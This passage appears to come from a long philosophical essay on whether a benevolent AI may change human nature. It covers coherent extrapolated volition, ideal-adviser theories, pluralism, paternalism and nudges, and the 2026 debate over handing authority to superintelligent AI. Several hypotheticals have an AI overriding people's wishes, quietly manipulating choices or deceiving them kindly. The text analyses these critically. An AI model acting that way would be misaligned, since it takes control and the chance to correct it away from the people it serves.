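He admitted that a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, or to make sure they grew up selfish too. He refused to prevent this with a list of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. The position paper *Position* (2026), which proposes aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, would set some limits anyway. It treats accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules as things almost any set of goals needs. If idealized humanity approved of kindly deception, an AI following CEV would deceive people, but these limits would forbid it. An AI bound by them could not, for example, calm Ines's temperament and tell her she had mellowed with age. The limits would do less to stop an AI that changed everyone openly and lawfully.

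In his later account on Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes a more elaborate response to a selfish majority. The extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors would get a yes-or-no vote on everyone's CEV. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate humanity again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If the contributors' volitions rejected that too, the AI would shut down.

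Combining volitions fairly can also go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. One proposal has representatives of different volitions negotiate, with a lottery to choose a dictator if they fail to agree. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that a small minority who sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else could then demand control of the whole future in return for not doing harm. Suppose this minority is 1% of people, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and any other dictator would create heaven. For everyone else, the lottery would be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so they would have reason to accept the demand. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the lottery. He wrote that anyone who might miss the point, potentially including himself, was not reliable enough to implement CEV.

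Arbital no longer presents coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a target for a first AI, because CEV is open-ended and even a phrase such as "know more" is hard to define without value judgments. According to Arbital, the first system should carry out limited tasks, and people could agree beforehand to use CEV for a later one. An early benevolent AI would then need some other rule for deciding whether to change people.

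### Whether an idealized self speaks for the present one

CEV resembles ideal-adviser theories, an older family of philosophical views on which what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want for her. In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, it is what her informed self would want her actual self to want. This distinction matters because the two selves have different needs. A person who already knows everything has no reason to look up a film's start time, but she can advise her ignorant self to do so.

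Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the adviser may be too different from the person to speak for her. Norlin (1995), reviewing *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gives the example of a woman who bluntly points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathize with the friends to understand how this hurts them. But if the woman lacks that empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover who shares her name wants it. Rosati thought the person might reply that her informed self is "not really her", according to Shemmer (2011) in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*.

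If a more forgiving Ines approved of the change, her approval would come from a mind that already contained it, as an uplifted ape's would. This is the most serious objection to using CEV to change human nature. It also applies to Fred, because the AI weakens his hatred before asking what he thinks of it.

The objection is weaker in Fred's case, because Fred already wishes to be free of hatred. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati along these lines by counting a person's ideals among her motives. An adviser can then speak for an ideal that the person holds but does not live up to. This gives the AI a reason to listen to the less hateful Fred, but not to the more forgiving Ines unless Ines already wanted to be more forgiving.

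Rosati was unsure how far her objection went. She allowed that an adviser might have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, if the adviser addressed the concerns that made someone seek a wider view. For example, Ines might want to know whether she has treated her sister unfairly, and a very different Ines could still help with that. Norlin suggests avoiding the objection by limiting "full information" to what the person is capable of knowing. The adviser would then be more like Ines, but would know less about the posthuman lives that Bostrom wants people to explore.

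Under Shemmer's more practical test, advice from an informed self should be justifiable, at least in principle, to the actual self or to someone she has good reason to trust. Suppose a man's fully informed self converts to a religion and wants the actual man to convert too. The conversion is consistent with the information but not required by it, so the actual man has no good reason to follow. By this test, an AI could not justify calming Ines just because a calmer Ines would prefer it. It would have to explain that preference in terms that Ines, or perhaps the friend she visited in prison, could reasonably accept. Shemmer thinks even this version doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by well-being, but it could still be a useful limit on advice.

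### An adviser who has lived every life

Rosati also doubted that a fully informed adviser could exist. To compare a life of close attention to others with a life of settled indifference, the adviser would have to appreciate both from the inside. According to Norlin, Rosati thought an adviser able to do this would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that she shows such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible.

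Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach "unworkable". In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author apply his four objections to CEV. First, a person's informed selves at different times may disagree. The next two objections concern an adviser who lives each possible life in turn, forgetting each before starting the next, and finally remembers them all. She might be unable to judge those lives fairly from her new point of view, or the process might drive her mad. Fourth, she might find her original life so limited that she would advise herself to die.

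Muehlhauser and his co-author suggest a parliament of many versions of the person, who vote and trade with one another. This combines the conflicting voices and avoids the amnesia, although no member would have lived all the lives under discussion. They also point out that CEV needs only a good enough estimate of what people value, whereas an ideal-adviser theory tries to define what people value. An imperfect parliament might therefore fail as a definition but be acceptable as an estimate.

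In a comment on their article, Yudkowsky said that the adviser should judge each possible life by the person's present values and accurate knowledge of what that life would be like, not by the values the person would have while living it. A version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea, he argued, but that is no reason to give him any. This answer helps guard against changes that cause people to approve of them. But it also limits what CEV could discover, since a posthuman life might be very good even if it seemed worthless by someone's present values.

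Another reader thought the adviser in Sobel's fourth case would recommend raising the person to the adviser's own level, not killing her, which would turn the objection into an argument for radical enhancement. Yudkowsky instead replies that people feel losses roughly twice as strongly as equal gains, so an adviser who compared an ordinary life with her own would see it as a terrible loss. If she judged the life on its own merits, she would recognize small improvements as real gains and have no automatic reason to recommend either death or a new nature.

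### Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self

Joe Carlsmith, who later helped write Claude's Constitution, doubts that an idealized self can settle what someone should value. *On the limits of idealized values* examines a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which holds that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes toward it (such as desires, commitments or judgments) after some process of idealization. The view had been Carlsmith's best guess about the nature of value, but he came to think that it could not supply an authoritative standard.

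He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. The patterns compute something the present Joe cannot understand, and they are probably not conscious. The present Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or he may have become an alien with Joe's memories. Yudkowsky's asymmetry would keep galaxy Joe from imposing the mirrors but might still let him veto the puppies.

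The first difficulty Carlsmith raises is that what someone's idealized self would want may be indeterminate. The order in which someone learns things could affect what she ends up wanting, so one person might have many fully informed selves. It is also not always clear which changes count as learning. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Its readers think they have seen the truth, while an altruist who has not read it may call it brainwashing. If idealized attitudes determine what is valuable, no independent fact about value could show who is right.

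The second difficulty is circularity. The AI could use Ines's present attitudes to decide how to idealize her, but those attitudes may conflict or be mistaken. Like Knobe, Carlsmith doubts that a desire about one's own desires should automatically take priority. If the AI instead used the procedure that an idealized Ines would choose, it would first need to know how to idealize her. Her approving of the procedure afterward would not be enough, because an AI could brainwash her into wanting only paperclips and being grateful for the change.

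Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem. He would first ask how someone would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then ask the resulting self how to continue, while tracking the growing distance from the original person. This avoids an endless loop, although someone still has to choose the first step. Carlsmith agrees that taking small steps, with each self approving the next, is a reasonable way to find better advice, but he objects to treating the result as the final authority on what a person should value.

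Carlsmith calls his third difficulty passivity. Suppose Ines always tries to do what her idealized self would do. If that self faces the same choice and asks what to do, Ines can only answer "whatever you would do". Eventually one of them has to decide. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to.

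In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) imagines Greenie, who wants friends, intellectual stimulation and, above all, to protect the environment. Her idealized selves might include a marine biologist, a banker who funds green technology and an eco-terrorist, and some of them would find the others repulsive. Because there is no neutral self to choose among them, Horne similarly concludes that the actual Greenie is free to decide which one has authority over her.

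An AI that accepted this could show Ines several of the people she might become, explain what each would think of her grudge, and leave the decision to her. Yudkowsky, who also denied that CEV has moral authority over someone who disagrees with it, would not have CEV do this. He guessed that an AI that argued with people or displayed its reasoning would harm them, because they should work out their own philosophies, so he wanted it to "shut up and help". If Ines understood why a wiser version of herself would choose a calmer temperament and still refused it, Carlsmith and Horne would give her the final say, but CEV could overrule her if enough of humanity's extrapolated volitions agreed.

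## Leaving the change to each person's choice

Under the pluralist answer, nobody could overrule Ines about her own temperament. A benevolent AI that followed it would tell her which changes it could make and how each would probably affect her. It would make a change only if she asked, and it would stop anyone who tried to force one on her.

Leaving the change to each person's choice rests on a right that transhumanists call morphological freedom. Anders Sandberg defended it in a 2001 talk, extending a person's right to her own body into a right to modify it as she wishes. He meant this as a negative right, so other people may not stop her but don't have to help her. It also protects people who want no changes. Sandberg thought that governments and large organizations had committed the worst abuses of medicine, and that this right would make it harder for them to impose a standard body on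 people. A benevolent AI would go further than the right requires by also supplying the changes.

Robert Nozick, who devised the experience machine, described a society that would suit such a right. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he listed people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and doubted that any one kind of life could be best for them all. Under his "framework for utopia", people may found whatever communities they like, as long as nobody has to join and everybody may leave. One town could ban enhancement while another required it. Unlike CEV, the framework doesn't require people to agree on what human beings should become.

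Nozick's framework depends on the right to leave a community, and communities that can alter minds could easily undermine that right. A town could remove its members' wish to leave and never lose anyone, even though they were free to go. An AI that guarded the framework would have to forbid this even for people who volunteered, or accept that joining some communities would be permanent.

### Help that leaves people something to do

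Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) is about what a far stronger helper should leave alone. It starts from the legal principle that courts follow precedent. The usual rationale is that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they can predict what judges will do. On this view, the purpose of the law is to give people predictable surroundings in which they can improve their own lives, not to make the world perfect.

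Yudkowsky thinks help can go wrong if it is so strong that the outcome no longer depends on what the person does, or if the person trusts it so much that she stops trying. In his example, an AI predicts that a man will earn $999,750, wants him to have at least $1,000,000, and gives him the missing $250. This AI would make up any shortfall, so he ends up with exactly $1,000,000 whenever he earns less than that. A second AI gives him a flat $1,000,000 on top of whatever he earns, so he ends up with $1,999,750 if the prediction is right. The second AI gives him 4,000 times as much but constrains him less, because every dollar he earns makes him a dollar richer.

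One could object that the man who received $250 did nearly all the work himself and would have had only $250 if he had then stayed in bed. But the AI would have foreseen him staying in bed and paid him more.

The same thing could happen to Ines through a series of small, polite interventions. Suppose an AI has decided that she will make peace with her sister. It mentions the debts. If that fails, it arranges the wedding table, and if that fails, it offers her a calming drug on a day when she is likely to accept. Ines agrees to everything, yet the sisters would have made peace whatever she did. An AI following Yudkowsky's advice would make the same facts and treatments available to anyone who looked for them, and do nothing more. He compares the ideal to gravity. People know gravity doesn't adapt to individuals, so they learn how it works and use it instead of praying to it to spare their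 airplanes. He also looks for ways to improve people's surroundings before considering altering the people, and would take personal change slowly.

One reader worried that rules good enough to help people might be too complicated for them to learn. Yudkowsky concedes that existing law is already too complicated, since nobody can know all the regulations. A comment under the essay proposes a constitutional requirement that one person be able to read all of the law in a month, with eight hours of sleep a night. A full account of the changes an AI could make to a human mind, with their side effects, would presumably be far longer, so people might need the AI's help to understand what it was offering.

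### When refusing becomes expensive

Suppose half of Ines's colleagues take a drug that lets them do without sleep. Nobody makes her take it, but her employer gets used to people who answer letters at four in the morning. She can still refuse, but she may lose her job if she does. Ordinary ambition would be enough to cause this problem, even if enhanced people never came to see their interests as separate from everyone else's, as Agar feared they would.

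The best reply is in Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, although he was discussing AI and rival value systems rather than enhanced people. Carlsmith expects biological humans to be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work as technology approaches its limits. But he distinguishes labor from the values that direct it and from the things people value. When a parent hires a guard to protect her children, the guard supplies the labor, the parent's care directs it, and the children are what she values. Similarly, an AI could earn a living for someone who had never changed herself. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and open to many objections. If it is roughly right, though, the sleepless colleagues gain nothing at work either, because an AI does the job better than any of them.

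Even then, people would still compete for things that an AI cannot make more of, such as public office, admiration and a particular person's love. Carlsmith next distinguishes races that leave everyone worse off, as when two countries build up huge arsenals because each fears the other. If everyone gives up sleep to get ahead, nobody gets ahead and everyone is short of sleep. Since they would all prefer a world without the race, they have reason to agree on a limit, and a trusted AI could enforce it.

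An agreement is no use against people who don't mind what they give up in the race. Carlsmith calls the extreme case "locust-like" values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. He doubts that good people can always copy a ruthless rival's strategy and put the resources they win to better use, because locusts may gain speed by destroying the things a good person wanted the resources for. A human example would be a candidate for office who has happily had his need for friends removed and campaigns without a break. Ines could match him only by giving up the loyalty she was trying to keep, and he has no reason to sign an agreement.

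Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably involve considerable restraint on competition, at least against locust-like values, and he worries about how much control this would take. One less worried reader thought it about 80% likely that defense will be easier than attack in space, so leaving those with locust-like values alone might reduce the future's expected value by only about 20%. If defense is similarly easier among people, an AI could protect those who refuse enhancement without policing everyone else. If it isn't, the AI must forbid some changes to keep refusal practical, and adults will not be free to become whatever they like.

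### Choosing for children

Nozick briefly imagined a "genetic supermarket", where parents would order their children's traits within moral limits. He liked it because no central authority would decide what future people are like. This is less reassuring for the child, because her parents would still decide what she is like. The right to leave doesn't help her much if they chose a temperament that keeps her from ever wanting to leave.

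In *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses in an essay, C. S. Lewis described two ways of shaping the young. Old birds teach young birds to fly, passing on something they live by themselves, while a poultry-keeper makes birds "thus or thus for purposes of which the birds know nothing." Parents might choose genes for a forgiving child as the old birds would, because they believe forgiveness is right and try to practice it, or as the poultry-keeper would, because they want a quiet house. An AI could ask the parents for their reasons, but the child would get the same temperament either way.

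The most workable reply comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future". An AI that respected this right could let parents prevent disease and perhaps improve a capacity useful in almost any life, such as memory. It would leave temperament to chance until the child was old enough to ask for a change. Nozick accepted a related limit, that children must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, even if their community would rather they didn't.

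Leaving the change to each person's choice works when the change can wait until the person is old enough to decide. But the moderate increase in brain growth that Bostrom and Sandberg thought might now be worthwhile would have to happen before birth. By the time the child was eighteen it would be too late, so waiting for her decision would amount to refusing on her behalf. Once the option exists, parents who leave everything to chance are also making a choice, and pluralism gives us no way to tell which choice is the child's own.

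### When everyone else changes

Ines could keep her temperament and still lose the life it suits. Suppose her friend, long out of prison, asks the AI to make him need company less. On the pluralist view he has every right to do so, but her loyalty is then worth much less to him. Or suppose most of her town becomes quick to forgive. Ines herself hasn't changed, but neighbors who once understood her grudge now think she is ill.

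People already convert, emigrate, get sober and divorce without asking permission from everyone who will miss the person they were. If each friend had a veto, the friend from prison would have to keep the character that Ines happened to like. The AI should not let her forbid the change, but it could tell him what she would lose, and he might care enough to refuse it, as Bostrom's Mr. Bloggs does for his wife's sake.

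This is convincing between two people, but less so for things that need many people, such as a language, a congregation or a way of mourning. Each person who leaves does little harm, but the last few are left without a community. Nozick would tell them to gather somewhere and start again, and an AI could make that far easier by finding them and paying for the move. But it couldn't make their way of life the norm again. Cases like this favor Yudkowsky's collective procedure over billions of separate choices.

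### Who writes the menu

An AI that only offers changes still has to decide what to offer, in what order and how to describe it. It could truthfully describe the same adjustment to Ines as "more forgiving" or as "less loyal". It also has to decide what happens to people who never answer. Most customers in the Californian electricity study kept whichever service they already had. If people treat temperaments the same way, an AI could preserve most of humanity by changing only those who ask, or transform most of it by enhancing everyone who doesn't object, and in either case report that everyone had chosen freely.

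*Free to Optimize* suggests telling honest menus from rigged ones by asking whether the AI would have shown Ines something different if it had expected her to choose differently. Yudkowsky thought the AI's reasoning matters as well as its actions. A reader suggested looking instead at what the AI would have done if the person had acted differently, which is simpler and would probably be easier for an outsider to check. An AI that shows everybody the same list under published rules passes either version of the test, while one that keeps rewording its offer until she accepts fails both.

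A standard list also has a drawback, because it can't include the warning that Ines's grudge and her loyalty come from the same temperament. The AI could reasonably leave the list unchanged and tailor its answers to her questions, although those answers could steer her too.

There is a decent argument that the default should be no change, at least for adults. Someone who has not changed can still choose to change later, but someone whose values have changed may no longer want to go back. This argument doesn't depend on believing that human nature is good as it is, but it does mean that a system built on free choice would lean toward preservation.

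### Who sets the rules

Somebody must still decide which changes are too dangerous to offer, how old a person must be to ask for one, and whether a town may remove its residents' wish to leave. Lewis warned that "each new power won by man is a power over man as well", and that the generation which masters human nature will rule all later ones. Carlsmith thinks something like this could happen soon. He adds that even a worldwide democratic process, if it took place within one generation, would involve very few people compared with everyone who came after. Even rules that let people choose their own temperaments would shape what later generations were inclined to choose.

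One possibility is to let the AI set these rules along with everything else. People in the field call this a handover, meaning that humanity gives an AI lasting authority over its direction. The writer Scott Alexander defended the idea in his 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), Alexander describes several versions and seems to favor the fifth, titled "God", in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Such an AI might well let everyone decide for themselves, but that choice would last only as long as the AI approved of it. If the AI concluded that people would be happier without envy, they would have no authority to refuse the change.

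Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes the reasoning of people who favor giving AI more authority. They think that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, withholding control would be irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should accept once statistics show that the cars are safer. The comparison is weaker for changing people. Everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, so safety statistics can justify accepting the cars, but no statistics could show that Ines would be better off with a cooler temperament.

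Teslo, a scientist who opposes handover, replies that humanity would be comfortable but no longer in charge of its own direction. She doesn't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most people would have consented to it. This objection applies even if the AI is perfectly kind, so it is more relevant here than her doubt that anyone could verify the kindness.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees that handover is a bad outcome but says every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI at all, is either worse or too unstable to last. This is awkward for pluralists, because an AI strong enough to protect every person who refuses enhancement from every enhanced rival already has decisive power over both, even if it uses that power only to keep the peace. They can answer that an AI people can overrule is not a ruler, but those people could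 also vote to stop it from protecting those who refuse.

The dispute became public in November 2026, when Mills reported in Axios that some employees at Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios had confused an AI that governs society with one that completes a task, such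 as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

Outsiders disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports AI handover. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer his support from his writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at the company. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for what any of these companies are building.

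Whatever Amodei privately believes, his distinction between tasks and government is useful for thinking about changing people. Designing a drug that reduces resentment is a task, while deciding whether chronic resentment is a disease, or whether every eighteen-year-old gets the drug unless she objects, is government. Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse than an AI would, and changing human nature seems a strong candidate for such a case. The distinction would be hard to maintain in practice, though, because if an AI designs all the drugs and also chooses which ones to develop first, it will have settled much of the question before any parliament discusses it.

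Elon Musk has suggested another way for people to keep some control. According to Mills, he expects humans to be "like pet Labradors" beside a superintelligence, but he has also backed technology that would join human brains to computers so that people keep an advantage. People would then enhance themselves instead of handing over control. This would also bring back a worse form of the pressure on people who refuse. If only enhanced people could follow what the AI was doing, Ines would have to change to have a real say in governing it.

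### What the public says it would accept

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% want humans to make all major decisions, 67% view an AI-run future negatively, and 59% reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) reports that about two thirds of respondents rejected a life like that of well-cared-for "pet dogs", with no material worries but little role or control.

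These answers don't show what people would think of an AI they trusted. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and people with that concern may not believe a pollster who tells them the AI is kind. The pet-dog result is harder to explain by distrust, because that question already assumes people would be comfortable. That result supports Yudkowsky's complaint about the Culture.

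None of these results is about changing people. The best-known American figures on that come from a Pew Research Center survey of November 2021, and opinion may have changed since. Pew asked about computer chips implanted in the brain to let people process information much faster and more accurately. Among respondents, 56% said widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13% said it would be a good idea, and 78% said they would not want such a chip themselves. They were much more divided over editing a baby's genes to greatly reduce its risk of serious disease, which 30% called a good idea for society and 30% a bad one, with the rest unsure.

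The gap between the answers on the chip and on gene editing suggests that many people still distinguish treatment from enhancement, though philosophers have had trouble drawing the line. The answers about society matter more for pluralism. Pluralism can work even if most people don't want a chip, as long as they tolerate neighbors who have one, but 56% thought that widespread use would be bad for everyone. If that majority voted to ban the chips, an AI would have to either obey the vote and withhold them from people who wanted them, or overrule the voters for the sake of personal choice.

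## When changing people for their own good is paternalism

If an AI made Ines calmer while she slept because she would be happier that way, it would be acting paternalistically even if she did become happier. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when an AI may, for the sake of a person's long-term flourishing, resist what she says she wants, and who has the standing to define flourishing. They leave both questions open. Philosophers have given several reasons why people shouldn't treat one another this way, but they mostly had in mind governments, doctors and relatives, who are often ignorant and sometimes selfish. Some of these reasons are much weaker when applied to a benevolent AI, which is neither.

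### Ignorance, error and abuse

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even a very ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. But an AI that has read everything Ines ever wrote might predict better than she could how she would feel a year after a reconciliation.

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* finds two kinds of argument against interference in Mill. The utilitarian kind creates only a presumption, which an AI's better knowledge could overcome. The other rests on the value of free choice itself. Mill wrote that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", and an AI's plan for Ines would not be her own, however much the AI knew. *What Is Wrong with Anti-Paternalism?* (Sládeček, 2024) argues that the utilitarian argument, which depends on who knows better, can also survive in particular situations where the person's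 own judgment should be decisive. Deciding whether a betrayal deserves eleven years of silence may be one of these situations, since the AI probably knows no fact that would settle it.

Another objection is that interference does more harm than good in the long run. Richard Arneson's encyclopedia entry on paternalism (1998) separates this objection from the claim that people have a right to autonomy whatever the consequences. Officials make mistakes, and some abuse their power. A benevolent AI would make fewer mistakes and have no selfish motive, so the objection is much weaker against it.

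One part of it gets stronger, though. A passage in Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) argues that experts who steer people's choices give ordinary people no way to correct them, and so have no systematic way to discover their own errors. A badly designed canteen at least annoys its diners, but a mistaken adjustment to Ines's brain might leave her grateful for it.

The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope counts the developmental value of choice among the strongest standard objections to hard paternalism. People learn to choose well partly by making bad choices, and an AI that always steered Ines to the right choice would deprive her of that practice. It could perhaps improve her judgment directly, but doing so without asking would be another change made for her own good.

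### The insult

Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), compared a person's authority over her own life to a nation's sovereignty. If a foreign army crosses the border, repairs the roads and goes home, it has still violated the country's sovereignty. On this view, the AI could tell Ines about the debts and point out a flaw in her reasoning, but it would have to respect any voluntary choice she then made, however good its reasons for disagreeing.

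Other philosophers think paternalism is wrong because it insults people. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, compares two influential versions of this view. For Seana Shiffrin, a paternalist substitutes her own judgment or agency for another person's, in a matter legitimately under that person's control, because she regards her own as superior. Jonathan Quong adds that the paternalist must be trying to benefit the other person, and must have a low opinion of that person's ability to manage the matter even with the relevant information. He thinks this treats an adult as if she could not rationally pursue her own good, and so lowers her moral status.

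Neither version requires a loss of liberty. In Fox's example, Angus is trying to give up smoking, and every morning his brother Malcolm buys up all of Angus's favorite brand from the local shops. Malcolm violates no right of Angus's and may even help him do what he wants. Yet Malcolm treats Angus like a child, because he acts behind his back instead of talking to him.

The example also matters for an AI that claims to serve someone's deeper wishes. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks whether the person is mistaken by a standard within her own outlook, which includes her "true" or "ideal" self, or by one wholly outside it. If Ines believed in forgiveness but couldn't manage it, an AI that made her forgiving would be correcting her by her own standard. But Malcolm was also correcting Angus by Angus's own standard, and Angus would still have reason to resent what he did.

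A benevolent AI is a problem for Quong because its low opinion of Ines's judgment might be accurate. Fox cites David Enoch, who denies that people have a moral right to be thought well of. Beliefs should follow the evidence, though acting on them can be wrong. So the AI does not wrong Ines merely by believing it could run her life better than she does.

Fox's own account works better here. He uses Stephen Darwall's distinction between appraisal respect, which people earn by being good at something, and recognition respect, which is due to anyone with a certain status. Serena Williams deserves more appraisal respect for her tennis than Fox does for his, but both have the same rights. Recognition respect doesn't depend on who would decide better, so an AI that rewrote Ines without asking would still fail to show it.

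Fox thinks genuine care softens the insult and partly excuses a paternalist who gets things wrong. Part of the excuse is that people can't always wait until they are sure someone needs help. The AI would care about Ines but have less of an excuse, because it could usually explain itself to her and wait for her answer.

### "As judged by themselves"

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend a milder kind of paternalism, which uses nudges. A nudge predictably changes people's behavior by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything or significantly changing the financial incentives. Using smaller plates in a canteen is an example. Their test for a nudge, which the economist Robert Sugden quotes from their 2008 book *Nudge*, is that it should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves", not by the planner.

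Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, shows how the test works when people already know what they want. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine, so his doctor sends him text messages. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packets finally make him quit. Both would have welcomed the help beforehand and are glad of it afterward. Many people are in Ted's position. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had a self-control problem.

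In other cases, the nudge creates the preference that people then use to judge it. Mary's health insurer enrolls her in the cheap Bronze plan, and she prefers it. If it had enrolled her in the expensive Gold plan, she would have preferred that. Thomas has a serious illness and can't decide whether to have an operation. He would follow his doctor's advice to have it or not, and be content with either choice. Sunstein accepts that the test can't determine which outcome is better in these cases, and that someone has to look directly at which would be better for Mary or Thomas.

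Sugden had taken the test to refer to "latent" preferences, which people supposedly have beneath their errors, and he doubts that psychology supports the idea. *Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges* raises the same problem, since behavioral economists have found that people construct preferences when they face a choice. But judging a nudge by the preferences people have afterward is no better. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sugden's reply that any nudge that changed Thomas's decision would then make him better off as judged by himself.

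Sunstein falls back on the claim that the test still rules out some nudges. In his example, Gretchen likes the high-calorie meals in her employer's canteen. After the employer moves the salads to the front, she eats salad and likes that too. If she had disliked it, the nudge would have failed the test. Sunstein admits that the test is less comforting when planners succeed in changing people's preferences, and he recalls the end of *1984*, where Orwell's hero has come to love Big Brother.

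This fallback works only because nudges are weak. A canteen manager can't make everyone enjoy salad, so some nudges will fail the test. An AI that could adjust brains could give Ines any temperament and make her glad to have it, so every change would pass. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if an AI's only aim is to satisfy the preferences people express, nothing in that aim distinguishes respecting their agency from shaping what they come to want.

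Changing the test to ask people only beforehand would protect Ines, who doesn't want the adjustment, but it would also count against some changes that seem harmless. Another of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, liked to talk on his phone while driving until a series of vivid warnings stopped him. Now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. He didn't want to stop beforehand, yet the warnings seem fine, presumably because they pointed to a danger he already had reason to avoid. The adjustment would give Ines no such reason. The test doesn't account for this difference in how the person's judgment changed.

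Even examining the reasons carefully may not help with some choices. Paul and Sunstein (2025) find in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test of whether people are better off by their own judgment gives no single answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

### Whether the means matter

Suppose either a year of argument or a night of brain adjustment would give Ines the same milder temperament. Levy, in *Cognitive Enhancement*, defends a parity principle on which only the effect on the person matters morally, not the means. Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel object that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities, leaving her with mental states that she controls less and that reflect her less. According to *Three Rationales for a Legal Right* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021), Bublitz and Merkel want the law to recognize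 a right to mental self-determination, just as it recognizes a right to bodily integrity.

It is hard to say what makes an intervention direct. Every influence on a person, including a conversation, begins with a physical process in her brain. Bublitz therefore rejects the distinction between arguments that work on the mind and drugs that work on the brain, in an exchange with Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer published with their 2015 reply, *Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally*. Speed doesn't separate direct from indirect interventions either. Psychedelic patterns on a screen affect a viewer's brain almost at once, while a hallucinogenic pill must first pass through her gut and into her blood.

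Focquaert and Schermer think the important difference is between active and passive interventions. Talk therapy requires effort, and the patient can consider each change as it happens and reject the ones she doesn't identify with. Deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes alter brain activity, works without her effort. Bublitz replies with counterexamples. A film about refugees may change a viewer's opinion of immigration while he sits on the sofa, whereas someone who has taken LSD may examine her own mind intensely. A patient can also turn off a brain stimulator within minutes but can't undo years of therapy.

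Bublitz concludes that control is what matters. He defines indirect interventions as those that reach people through their senses, and argues that people have more control over these because humans evolved to process sensory signals. Focquaert and Schermer largely agree, and add that people are less likely to reflect properly on changes that are abrupt or hidden from them.

Control is a good criterion, but the senses may not protect it well against a very capable AI. Suppose the AI knows about the debts and also knows that Ines's sister once read her angriest letter aloud at a party. If it mentions only the debts, Ines may reason well and still reach the conclusion the AI chose for her. This makes an argument from such an AI more suspect than the same argument from a friend. It still leaves her more control than the adjustment would, because a cousin might tell her about the party and she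 could change her mind again.

Two accounts of mental rights judge an influence by whether it works through reasons, not by whether it works through the senses. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Thomas Douglas defends a right against some influences that change mental states through processes insensitive to the relevant reasons. The clearest violations are brain interventions without consent, but he also includes subliminal images and the loot boxes that computer games use to condition players. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* is stricter. It holds that influencing someone's thinking is fully permissible only if the influencer tries to engage her rational faculties, which also excludes many nudges.

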